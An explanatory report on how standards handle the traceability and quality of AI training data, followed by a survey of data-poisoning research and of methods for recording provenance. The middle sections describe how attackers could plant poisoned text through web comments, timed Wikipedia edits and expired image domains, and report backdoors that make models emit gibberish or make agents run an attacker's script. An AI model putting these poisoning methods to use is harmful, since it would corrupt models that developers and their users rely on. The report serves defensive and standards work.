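# Traceability and quality of training data in AI security standards

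## Training data, traceability and the gap in security standards

Training data is the set of examples from which a machine-learning system learns its behaviour. Programmers write the learning procedure, but not the rules that the finished system, called the model, applies. Training derives these rules from the examples and stores them as numbers called parameters. Large models usually go through one very large training run (pre-training) and then smaller ones that adjust the result (fine-tuning), and both depend on data in the same way.

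Whoever can change a model's training data can change the model. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the FBI and other agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, starts from this point. In data poisoning, someone deliberately adds or alters training data to change how the trained model behaves. Sometimes the aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

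Security standards bodies have recently begun to ask developers for records of where their data came from and what happened to it, and for evidence that the data suits its purpose. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a review for the European Union's cybersecurity agency ENISA, found that standards at the time gave a good deal of guidance on tracing a company's processes but much less on tracing the data itself.

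### How a dataset comes about

The steps between the world and a trained model make up the data supply chain. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security* (2021), a report from one of Europe's three official standards bodies, splits it into acquisition, curation, training and testing, and deployment, after which new data usually comes in and the cycle starts over. Suppose a company wants a model that recognises road signs. (The company is invented; the steps are ETSI's.)

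The company first collects photographs. Some come from cameras on its own cars, some from a delivery firm that sells its dashcam footage, and some from public websites. A few thousand are synthetic images from another company's generator, because real photographs of rare signs are hard to find. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), the first part of an international standard, names the parties involved. The data originator created the data, the data holder has legal control over who may process it, and the data user processes it with the holder's permission. The delivery firm may be both originator and holder of its dashcam footage. The originator of a photograph from the web may be a hobbyist who has never heard of the company and could have put anything in the picture. ETSI considers acquisition the stage most vulnerable to outsiders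 inserting their own samples.

The photographs then go into storage, probably with a cloud provider. According to ETSI, this gives the customer less visibility and control over where the data is stored, and the data crosses more networks, but the largest providers usually protect it better than a company's in-house system would.

Next the company's engineers remove blurred frames and duplicates, convert everything to one format and merge the four collections. They also augment the data by adding altered copies (cropped, resized or mirrored) so that the model trains on more varied images. Augmentation can introduce errors even without an attacker. For example, mirroring a "keep left" sign turns it into a "keep right" sign, and if the label stays the same, the model trains on a wrong label.

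The images also need labels, so the company sends them to an annotation contractor, whose staff type in what each sign means. ETSI sees the greatest opportunity for harmful changes in this whole processing stage, because the people doing the work need access to the raw data and permission to change it. Outsourcing adds to the risk, particularly where one contractor handles data for several companies.

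The engineers then set some photographs aside for testing and train on the rest. They may well start from a model that someone else has already trained on general images, which saves money but adds a second supply chain, with sources and annotators the company has never seen. The NSA guidance warns that bad data used to train one model can compromise every later model built on it. After release, customers' cars send back new photographs, the company retrains, and the process repeats.

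By this count, a fairly large number of parties have handled the dataset: drivers, a delivery firm, strangers on the web, the operator of an image generator, a cloud provider, annotators and engineers. ETSI cites research on British organisations in which most processed their data in-house, though some outsourced the work to third parties or even to customers.

### Five properties that come apart

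Provenance is the record of where data came from, who supplied it and when it was obtained. Lineage is the record of how the original data became the data used in training, through filtering, labelling, merging and augmentation. Sources define these terms differently. The ISO/IEC definition of provenance centres on a dataset's origin, authenticity and ownership. The *provenance* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also covers later changes, and NNLM's *Data Provenance*, a page for medical researchers, treats "data lineage" as a synonym. The distinction is still useful because different people hold the two kinds of information. The company's own logs should show who cropped which images, but only the delivery firm knows where its cars were filming in March.

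Traceability is the ability to follow data from source to model and back, using both kinds of record. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Traceability of AI Models* (2024) describes it as monitoring a model's whole life cycle, including its data and the details of its training. Both directions matter equally. If the annotation contractor turns out to have employed a saboteur, the company needs to find every model that learned from that person's labels.

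Data quality is how well data meets stated needs such as accuracy, completeness, consistency and representativeness. ISO/IEC defines it by the organisation's own requirements in a specified context, so photographs that are good data for a daytime model can be poor data for one that has to work at night. A developer who sets low requirements can therefore truthfully report high data quality.

Data integrity means that nobody has altered the data without authorisation since a given moment. NIST's *data integrity* entry gives several similar definitions. The usual check uses a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. The company computes the hash when the footage arrives and again before training, then compares the two.

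Each property can hold while others fail. Here are five versions of the road-sign dataset:

| Property it has | What is in order | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | A contract and dated delivery notes show that one firm filmed everything in Lisbon in March | Nobody logged the later processing or which models used the data; an intruder has swapped some files; half the labels are wrong |
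| Lineage | A log lists every crop, merge and relabelling since the download | Nobody knows who put the original archive online, or which models used the result; an intruder has changed the stored copy; the labels are poor |
| Traceability | Records link each photograph to its camera, to every logged change and to the two models trained on it | The records hold no hashes, so an intruder's edits went unseen, and nearly every photograph shows the same motorway |
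| Data quality | The labels are right, and the photographs cover every sign, season and hour on the company's list | No record of source or processing exists, and a contractor without permission to edit the file quietly corrected the labels |
| Data integrity | The file still matches the hash that its anonymous uploader posted | The source is unknown, no log of earlier changes exists, no record connects the file to a model, and the labels are wrong |

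The traceability row is a slight exception, because the company needs provenance and lineage records to trace its data. Traceable data can still easily lack integrity or quality.

Training data can pass origin and integrity checks and still be full of errors. For example, a company may buy a file from a known supplier and find that its hash matches the one in the contract, even though many labels are wrong because the supplier's annotators were careless before the hash was computed. The match confirms only that the file is the one the supplier shipped, errors included. IADC Lexicon's *Data Integrity* page, from the drilling industry, reproduces a note in an industrial-automation standard saying that the term covers the constancy of data values, not what they represent or whether their source is trustworthy.

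A known origin, an unaltered file and harmless content are separate facts that each need their own evidence. High scores for data quality don't show that the content is harmless, because a few dozen planted images among a million barely change an accuracy figure.

Some official documents define "integrity" much more broadly. The NSA guidance borrows a definition from the US intelligence community, under which integrity is the degree to which people can trust data because of its provenance, lineage and conformance with business rules. ETSI's 2021 report defines it as assurance of accuracy and completeness. The file of wrong labels would fail under either of these definitions, although it passes under NIST's. A buyer who reads "data integrity verified" in a supplier's paperwork would do well to ask which definition the supplier used.

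Hashes also stop matching after authorised changes to a file. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, written for a scheme that attaches signed origin records to files, uses the example of MNIST, a well-known set of handwritten digits that users download in compressed form. Decompressing the file changes its bytes and therefore its hash. Under the C2PA scheme, the record for the uncompressed file can name the compressed one as its ingredient, so a user can confirm that one came from the other, which a hash alone can't show. But ETSI (2024) points out that a malicious party could alter lineage data too, such as the named creator of a dataset or the log of its processing, and leave the developer with a coherent but false history.

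### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers traditionally protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means only authorised people can access information. Integrity, for a whole system, means that information and the methods that process it remain correct and complete. Availability means authorised users can access and use the system when they need to.

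Attacks on confidentiality, availability and integrity all have AI versions, and Bezombes and colleagues give examples. An attacker can breach confidentiality by stealing a model's parameters, or by sending it carefully chosen queries to learn about its training data. Membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given item was in that data, is an attack of this kind. An attacker can target availability with a "sponge example", an input built to make the model compute for as long as possible. Poisoning and evasion are attacks on integrity. In evasion, the attacker doesn't alter the model but makes small changes to its inputs that produce large errors. These categories can overlap. ETSI observes that poisoning a model until its mistakes make it useless is really an attack on availability.

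"Integrity" can mislead because the word applies to both data and models. Suppose a stranger puts doctored photographs of stop signs on a public website, and a company collects them in the ordinary way as training data. Nobody has altered the company's data without authorisation, and every hash still matches, so the data has integrity in NIST's sense. Yet the attack on the model's integrity has succeeded. Most conventional security amounts to locking down the data store, which does nothing about data that was already harmful when it was collected.

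### What a standard does

A standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out an agreed way of doing something. Most international standards come from ISO and IEC, whose members are national standards bodies and whose technical committees write the standards. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC adopt many of these and write others, and ETSI also writes standards. Standards are voluntary, but organisations have more reason to follow one when a customer writes it into a contract or when a law attaches some benefit to following it, as EU law does with harmonised standards.

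A standard consists largely of provisions, which are single numbered requirements or recommendations, and the verb shows which kind each one is. "The developer shall record the source of each dataset" is a requirement, so a developer has to do it to conform. With "should" in place of "shall", it becomes a recommendation, which a developer can skip and still claim conformity. (ETSI's drafting rules ban "must", except in quotations.) Many documents from standards bodies contain no "shall". ETSI's 2021 and 2024 reports explain problems and survey remedies but set no requirements, so a company can't conform to them.

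Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that requirements are met, either through the developer's internal checks or through an independent organisation's examination of the system. Bezombes and colleagues note that companies comply at the level of the organisation with ISO 9001, the main quality-management standard, and ISO/IEC 27001, its counterpart for information security. A certificate shows that the company has a managed way of working, but it isn't evidence about any particular model, let alone the photographs used to train it.

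Assessments also need competent assessors. Bezombes and colleagues found no standard that adequately covered cybersecurity and described the skills of those who audit, test and certify AI systems, and they worried that unqualified assessors could bias the market. The EU's AI Act relies on such assessments for systems it classes as high-risk. In *The risk of unreliable standards*, Casarosa (2024) argued that the Act's cybersecurity requirements are not detailed enough to make the resulting certificates trustworthy.

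### The gap in 2023

Bezombes and colleagues distinguish a narrow and a broad definition of the cybersecurity of AI, and their findings depend partly on which one is used. The narrow definition covers the traditional protection of AI components, and the data and processes around them, against attacks on confidentiality, integrity and availability. The broad definition adds features of trustworthiness, including data quality, human oversight, robustness, accuracy, explainability, transparency and traceability.

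The analysis relies mainly on the narrow reading but also includes the broader one, because the two support each other. People who oversee a system to catch ordinary failures will also notice some attacks, and a process for checking and tracing data helps against an attacker who has got past other defenses.

The distinction affected which committee wrote which standards. CEN and CENELEC had assigned cybersecurity in the narrow sense to one joint committee, JTC 13, and AI, including its trustworthiness features, to another, JTC 21, so traceability fell to the AI committee. Poisoning, one of the attacks that tracing should help uncover, is an attack on integrity and so falls within the cybersecurity committee's subject. Bezombes and colleagues warned in general terms of duplicate and conflicting standards for the same characteristic, and recommended formal links between cybersecurity and AI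 committees.

They were fairly unconcerned about existing standards overall, arguing that AI is essentially software and that standards for software security and quality mostly apply to it, given some guidance. Guidance could, for example, point out that poisoning is a form of data manipulation, which quality-assurance standards already cover. Those standards never mention poisoning, so a reader might not make the connection.

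Traceability was one area where this argument did not hold. Standards built around ISO 9001 covered process traceability, but the traceability of data and AI components through their life cycles "remains largely unaddressed", according to the review. This problem applied to most of the threats the review considered.

The reasons it gave are easy to see in the road-sign company. Data comes from many sources and is then repeatedly transformed and augmented, so the photograph that reaches the model may be several steps removed from the original. AI components often incorporate work by third parties or open-source projects, each with its own history. There can also be too much data to check by hand.

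Traceability was meant to help with three faults in particular: bias, such as a set of faces that leaves out people with certain traits; deliberate poisoning; and mislabelling, whether deliberate or accidental, such as a picture of a dog labelled "wolf". Bezombes and colleagues seem to overstate what traceability procedures can do when they write as if these could *ensure* that data is free of such faults. A lineage record may show that one annotator labelled every wolf in the set, which is extremely useful once somebody suspects those labels, but somebody still has to look at the pictures. Traceability helps most with bias, because a provenance record showing that every photograph came from one city is already a reason for concern.

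The review is somewhat inconsistent about the size of the gap. According to its main analysis, standards do not fully address data traceability. According to its conclusions, the matter is largely unaddressed "in practice", despite good coverage in various standards or drafts, including two then in preparation, ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI and the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality. These statements can both be true, since a developer can hardly certify against a draft, but they call for different remedies. Committees need to write any standards that are missing, but writing more won't help much if nobody applies the existing ones. The official recommendation, that standards should reflect the traceability and lineage of data, fits the problem of missing standards better.

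The 2023 finding is an expert judgement based on partial access to standards that were still changing. Bezombes and colleagues mainly reviewed documents from the bodies whose standards the EU can harmonise. One inventory of the wider field listed more than 250 AI-related documents, but they reported that outsiders could read almost none of the text, especially in draft, and could judge little beyond the titles. Their finding does agree with that of ETSI, which looked for legal, policy or standards frameworks specifically on the security of the data supply chain for its 2021 report and found none.

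Better drafting of standards could not solve the problem of systems that learn continuously, retraining on data they gather while in use. Bezombes and colleagues call poisoning easy under these conditions, since checking the quality of incoming data in real time is very hard. ETSI's 2021 report describes a chatbot that learned from its users. Within 24 hours of its release, a coordinated campaign had made its messages increasingly offensive, and its makers withdrew it. According to the 2023 review, continuous learning in a high-risk system would require continuous validation of the data, continuous monitoring and risk assessment, and if necessary continuous certification. These measures were conceivable, but carrying them out was still a research problem. There was also no agreement on how often a developer must retrain a system before its learning counts as continuous.

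Conformity assessment examines a system as it stands on a particular date, which is a problem when the training data keeps changing. If the road-sign company retrains every night on photographs from its customers' cars, the dataset an assessor approved in May is no longer the one in use in June. Under the 2025 NSA guidance, developers need to verify and validate again each time new data or user feedback enters the model, and to handle that data as securely as the original training set. The guidance does not explain how a company could do this every night.

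Several of the missing documents have since appeared. ETSI published its report on the traceability of AI models in February 2024, and the first part of the ISO/IEC 5259 series came out that July. According to arc42's *ETSI EN 304 223* page, ETSI published a full European Standard on baseline security for AI models and systems in December 2025, which includes data poisoning among the risks.

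## How corrupted data enters a training set and how much is needed

To poison a model, an attacker has to get enough bad examples into its training data to change what the model learns. For years, research concentrated on the effects of poisoning. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed to hundreds of papers that assumed an attacker could alter the dataset, and investigated whether that was possible.

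### Public web pages

Most of the text for pretraining language models comes from automated crawls of the web, so an attacker only needs to put text on a page that a crawler will visit. An attacker can do this by running a website, but can reach far more pages by leaving comments on other people's websites.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text planted in web comments would reach a training set. They scanned about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers train on, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They replaced the comments with test messages in their own copies of such pages, then ran the copies through the software that prepares the open dataset Dolma 3. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the messages, and only 5.5% of those passed the filters for language,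 quality and other criteria. Multiplying the three figures gives about a 0.13% chance that an attempt to plant a message on a randomly chosen page reaches the training set.

Even Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Graf and colleagues estimate that to get 250 corrupted documents into a training set, a number discussed below, an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages, which they think automated commenting could manage. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. By the same figures, an attacker who skipped such pages would need only about 6,000 comments. The researchers posted nothing on live sites, so their estimate leaves out spam filters and moderators, and it is based on one developer's filtering software.

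Online adverts also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, but they proved useless for poisoning because the text that crawlers keep doesn't include them. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this rewriting removed gibberish but left about two-thirds of the false claims intact.

Wikipedia lets anyone edit, and its volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes. Training sets, however, use the complete copies of the encyclopedia that Wikipedia publishes twice a month, and Carlini and colleagues noticed that the copying schedule was predictable. A malicious edit made just before an article is copied stays in the published copy permanently, even if a volunteer soon reverts it on the live site. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English articles this way, though the estimate leaves out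 bans and editing limits, which would lower the figure. Of the 35 other language editions they checked, 22 were more exposed. They suggested that Wikipedia copy articles in random order, or delay each copy's release and apply trusted moderators' corrections first.

### Shared datasets and models

Image datasets with hundreds of millions of pictures are expensive to store and raise copyright and privacy problems, so their maintainers often publish only a list of web addresses with a caption for each picture. People who train on the dataset download the pictures themselves, perhaps years later. The list stays the same, but whoever controls an address can change what it delivers.

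The domains that host a dataset's images can also change owners. If an owner stops paying for a domain name, anyone can buy it and put a different image at the old address. The curators saw the original image, but anyone who downloads the dataset after the swap gets the replacement with the original caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning. An attacker needs no access beyond what buying the lapsed domain provides.

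An attacker can control some of the pictures in a web-based training set by buying expired domains that had hosted them. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which list roughly 400 million and 750 million pictures. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M and 0.10% of COYO-700M. A larger share of domains had expired in older lists, and $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, a collection of faces from 2014. New lists were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it was released, 0.10% of its pictures were already on domains that an attacker could buy for under $1,000.

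People were still downloading these datasets. Carlini and colleagues bought a few lapsed domains from each one, served no images, and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. To test whether such small shares would matter, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, about 0.00025% of it, and trained a model on it. The model put a chosen image in the wrong category in 60% of trials. When they tried to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsuitable, they succeeded more than 90% of the time.

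As a defence, they proposed that maintainers publish a hash of every picture alongside its address. Six of the datasets now do this, but harmless resizing and re-encoding also break the match. They had no comparable defence for crawls of the whole web, since nobody holds a trusted original. They suggested accepting an item only if it appears on many separate sites, but left the details to later work.

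Trained models circulate much as datasets do, and an attacker needs only to publish something that other people choose to download. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes the risk from adapters, small add-on files that adjust a model's behaviour. People share and merge adapters, and a backdoor in one can survive the merging. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, Microsoft, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and saved models can lead coding agents, which write and run software, to execute an attacker's code.

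### Contractors, users and insiders

An attacker can corrupt labels by getting hired at an annotation contractor or bribing someone who works there. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied the practicalities of such infiltration much less than those of poisoning the web. A data vendor is in an even stronger position, because it can alter a whole delivery before the developer sees any of it.

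An attacker needs only an account to poison a model through user feedback, provided the developer trains on that feedback. Many developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train the model to give answers like the preferred one. Souly and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which researchers installed backdoors by tampering with such preferences. The chatbot that ETSI described learned more directly from its users, who made it offensive within a day.

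An insider has write access to the stored data or to the list that everyone else downloads. Carlini and colleagues deliberately left insiders out and assumed that maintainers and the people who run the download tools behave honestly, so their defences don't cover an employee who changes a picture before anyone computes its hash.

### The 250-document experiment

Before 2025, researchers usually measured the strength of a poisoning attack by the share of training data it needed. This measure was fairly reassuring because even 0.1% of a very large dataset is more text than most attackers could realistically insert.

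In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published what was then the largest test of pretraining poisoning (Souly et al.). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size got about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a standard ratio, so the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions.

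Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A model with the backdoor also produces gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this by comparing the perplexity (roughly, how unpredictable the text is) of the models' output with and without the trigger. An increase in perplexity of more than 50 meant the text was visibly broken.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. The attack worked about as well on the largest model even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller.

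In other settings, too, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model, from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The finding held as they varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, and fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service gave the same result.

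### Why a count is worse for the defender than a percentage

If 250 documents are enough to poison a model whatever the size of its dataset, a larger dataset offers no protection. It is easier to attack, because it draws on more places where someone could plant a document. If poisoning instead required 0.1% of the data, an attacker would need 260 million tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment. A model with ten times the data would require ten times as many, so the size of the dataset would provide some protection.

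Filters also have to be much better. If an attacker plants 5,000 documents and a filter catches 90% of them, 500 get through, twice as many as were needed in the experiment. A random check of a few thousand documents would almost certainly miss them all. If a standard capped contamination at, say, 0.01% of a dataset, a successful attack of this kind could stay well below the limit.

Damage to a model's general ability does depend on the share of training text that is corrupted. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted much larger fractions of the text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative loss Δ followed a power law, Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where ε is the corrupted fraction and the exponent a varies with model size and training time. For 250 documents in the largest dataset, ε is under two millionths,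 so the relative loss should be far too small to notice. A developer who monitors only overall quality would therefore probably miss a backdoor, even though they would probably detect large-scale corruption.

### Limits of the result

Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour to plant, and Anthropic's own summary limits the finding to simple, low-stakes backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems (2026)* objects that stealing data or writing subtly insecure code may take more examples, and that 13 billion parameters is far fewer than the leading models have.

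Souly and colleagues also tested the pretrained models before the later training that turns them into assistants, so the backdoor might not survive to release. When they kept training the language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report (2026)* describes a 2024 study that poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data. Three of four planted behaviours survived later training: producing gibberish, repeating false beliefs and leaking prompts. The fourth, obeying harmful requests, persisted less. Gibberish survived even at 0.001%. But that study trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so it can't show whether a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough.

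### What happened with a harmful behaviour

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poisoned data. They then trained each model further on clean data to make it an agent that could issue commands on a computer. The poison was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server when it encountered a trigger. One trigger was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which can appear in a user's own request without the attacker doing anything.

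The backdoor survived, and with the file-path trigger the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, and on about half of single attempts. With the rare characters it did so on 10.5% of prompts. Poison written as ordinary prose that stated the false rule as a fact worked far better than sample conversations that showed an agent obeying it, which reached only 3.2% with the file-path trigger. Ordinary prose is also harder to spot when filtering data. After pretraining, the poisoned models scored within a point of the clean ones on standard tests of general ability.

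But 0.1% of this dataset is roughly half a million documents. Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller numbers. The table gives the share of prompts on which the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts when the rare-character trigger was used. A dash means they report no run.

| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
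| 2,500 | 0.1% | – | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

With the file-path trigger, 250 documents had no effect at any of the three sizes. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) appears under the line "It takes fewer than 300 poisoned files to mislead a LLM". That claim is true for making a model produce gibberish but, on this evidence, false for hijacking an agent.

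The table isn't enough to tell whether the required number of documents stays constant for this behaviour, but at a higher level. If only the count mattered, 50,000 documents should have worked about equally well on the two larger models, and they didn't. But each cell is a single training run, and results vary a lot between runs. At 0.1% poison, three runs of the largest model that differed only in their random starting point gave results from 3.8% to 20.0%.

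Hu and colleagues found that larger models retained the backdoor better. With the file-path trigger, the rates were 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7%, from the smallest model to the largest. Graf and colleagues found the reverse for a different behaviour. They planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often the model favoured the same company. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the preference of their smallest model (65 million parameters) shifted by 18.6 percentage points after pretraining, and 7.4 points remained after clean fine-tuning. For their largest model (1.3 billion parameters), the shift fell from 19.0 points to 2.6.

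One possible explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning gives a model plenty of practice at answering questions, which could remove a general bias, but never shows it the trigger and so never corrects the response to it. The format of the poisoned data may also matter, since Graf and colleagues mostly used sample conversations, which worked poorly for Hu and colleagues. But the effect of a version without speaker labels also faded, so format is at most part of the explanation. Neither group trained a model close to the size of a leading commercial one.

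### Clean data can make it worse

Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data did little to weaken an attack during fine-tuning. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where it strengthens one. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on them still answered in English. After the researchers added 100,000 harmless lists for other users to the training data, the resulting model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise.

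One explanation is that when every example mentions Michael, nothing in the data shows that the name matters. Clean examples of the same task without the name would provide the contrast. Clean data had the same effect in a small image classifier, where no model was secretly passing a trait to another. When trained on 500 images of handwritten digits that carried a white patch and the wrong label "7", the classifier labelled other patched digits as 7 only 9.8% of the time. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch raised this to 60.5%.

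A company that buys data could fine-tune a test model on a vendor's dataset, find nothing wrong, then merge the dataset with its own clean examples of the same task and end up with a backdoor. Clarke and colleagues warn that audits that look at one dataset at a time can miss this. The clean data has to resemble the poisoned data for the effect to occur, and unrelated material weakened it. Too few poisoned examples had no effect, however much clean data was added.

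### Medical misinformation

An attacker who wants a model to spread falsehoods may not need a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*), Alber, Yang and Alyakin (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular public training dataset, by planting false medical information in it. A small amount was enough to produce models that could endanger patients. AMPLYFI (2025), a market-intelligence company, gives the share as 0.001% of the training data. That is about six times the share that 250 documents made up of the largest model's training data in the gibberish experiment. A defender can't tell from a percentage for one dataset whether the attack would need more text in a larger one.

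According to the study's supplement, most of the medical terms in The Pile come from PubMed, the US government's collection of medical papers and abstracts. So a dataset can get its medical content mainly from respectable journals and still produce a dangerous model. The names of particular drugs were among the rarest terms, and a lie about a rarely mentioned drug presumably has less true text contradicting it. The remedy in the paper's abstract checks the finished model's answers against a database of established medical relationships.

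### Incidents and demonstrations

In all of these experiments, researchers poisoned their own models or their own copies of public data. Carlini and colleagues also looked for real attacks through expired domains by searching for sites where both the owner and the pictures had changed. They found one match in a dataset for which they had the original pictures, and none in LAION-400M. The match was a domain speculator who was showing adverts. These results are less reassuring than they would be for most kinds of attack, because an untriggered backdoor does no visible harm.

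By 2026 some people were openly trying to corrupt training data. Poison Fountain, which launched that January, gives website owners links to faulty code that they can hide in their pages for AI companies' crawlers to collect. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, relays an anonymous claim that its members work for major US AI companies. If so, they are insiders using a method that requires no inside access. Landymore left open how many sites would join and whether companies would filter the code out. An attempt of this kind becomes a poisoning incident only once it changes a trained model.

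In a case from August 2026, misinformation groups got the AI search summary of DuckDuckGo, a search engine, to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). The false summary probably did not come from corrupted training data, although the article treats the case as data poisoning. AI search summaries generally draw on pages that the search engine fetches when someone asks a question, so a few false posts can produce a false summary without entering a training set.

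## How the origin and history of a dataset are recorded

Suppose a developer learns that a website served poisoned text for two weeks last spring. To find out whether any of it entered a model's training data, the developer needs to know which pages the crawler fetched, and when. The site has probably changed since, so someone must have recorded this during the crawl.

### What goes into a record

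The road-sign company can start a record when the delivery firm's dashcam footage arrives, and add an entry at each later step. After the first round of cleaning it might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | Dashcams on 40 vans, Lisbon, 1–31 March |
| Supplier | The delivery firm, under a named contract |
| Time of retrieval | 2 April, 09:14 UTC |
| Licence | Training allowed, resale of images forbidden |
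| Content hash | One hash for each file, as delivered |
| Transformation | Blur filter, code version 4f2c, threshold 0.6, run on 3 April, with hashes of the input and the output |
| Dataset version | Road signs 2.1.0 |

Source and supplier need separate entries because a supplier may be reselling what someone else filmed. The time matters most for material from the web, where the same address can show different pictures in different years. ETSI's security standard names source and time as the minimum for public data. Each licence covers one delivery, so a dataset merged from four collections may come under four sets of terms.

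The transformation entry needs the most detail. Many different programs could fit the description "removed blurred frames". If the entry gives the settings and the exact code version (the identifier that version-control software assigns to each saved state of a program), another engineer can rerun the step and check that the output has the same hash. As an example of what happens without such detail, ETSI cites a paper in *Nature* which reported that a model had outperformed radiologists at breast cancer screening in certain settings. Critics objected that missing code and thin documentation undermined the paper's scientific value.

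Some steps in preparing a dataset can give different results when repeated. Two annotators may label the same photograph differently, and a language model that rewrites web pages may produce new wording each time. For these steps, the company has to keep the output and record who or what produced it. It also needs a hash of the finished dataset, because people sometimes forget to change the version number.

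### The record as a graph

A list of entries becomes awkward once datasets split and merge. The PROV model from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web, treats the record as a graph. *PROV-XML* (Hua, Tilmes and colleagues, 2013) describes provenance in terms of the entities, activities and people involved in producing a thing. For a dataset, the entities are versions of the data and the activities are steps such as filtering. PROV's wider term for the people is "agents", which also covers companies and software.

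Part of the road-sign record, with PROV's own names for the links, looks like this:

```
road-signs-2.1.0   wasGeneratedBy     labelling run
labelling run      used               clean-frames
labelling run      wasAssociatedWith  annotation contractor
clean-frames       wasGeneratedBy     blur filter run
blur filter run    used               march-footage
blur filter run    wasAssociatedWith  company engineer
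march-footage      wasAttributedTo    delivery firm
```

The links point backwards in time, from each product to its origin. A reader can follow them from version 2.1.0 to the delivery firm, or in reverse from the contractor to every dataset that includes the contractor's labels. If the company later merges in photographs from the web, the merging step has two "used" links.

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2012) defines a general model that each field can extend with its own information. It does not prescribe what to record about a dashcam or a licence, for example, so two organisations can both use PROV and still record quite different things.

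### One hash for many files

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Nobody has published a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as a given one.

If the company hashed the whole dataset as a single file, a mismatch would show only that something had changed. A Merkle tree can also help identify which files changed. To build one, the company hashes each file, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one value remains, called the root.

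This example tree covers four files, A to D, with the hashes 12, 47, 80 and 33. A toy function, simple enough to check by hand, combines a left value *x* and a right value *y* by taking the remainder when 3*x* + 7*y* is divided by 97.

```
                root: 27
              /          \
          AB: 74        CD: 83
          /    \        /    \
       A: 12  B: 47  C: 80  D: 33
```

For A and B, 3 × 12 + 7 × 47 = 365, which leaves 74. For C and D, 3 × 80 + 7 × 33 = 471, which leaves 83. Combining 74 and 83 gives 803, which leaves a root of 27.

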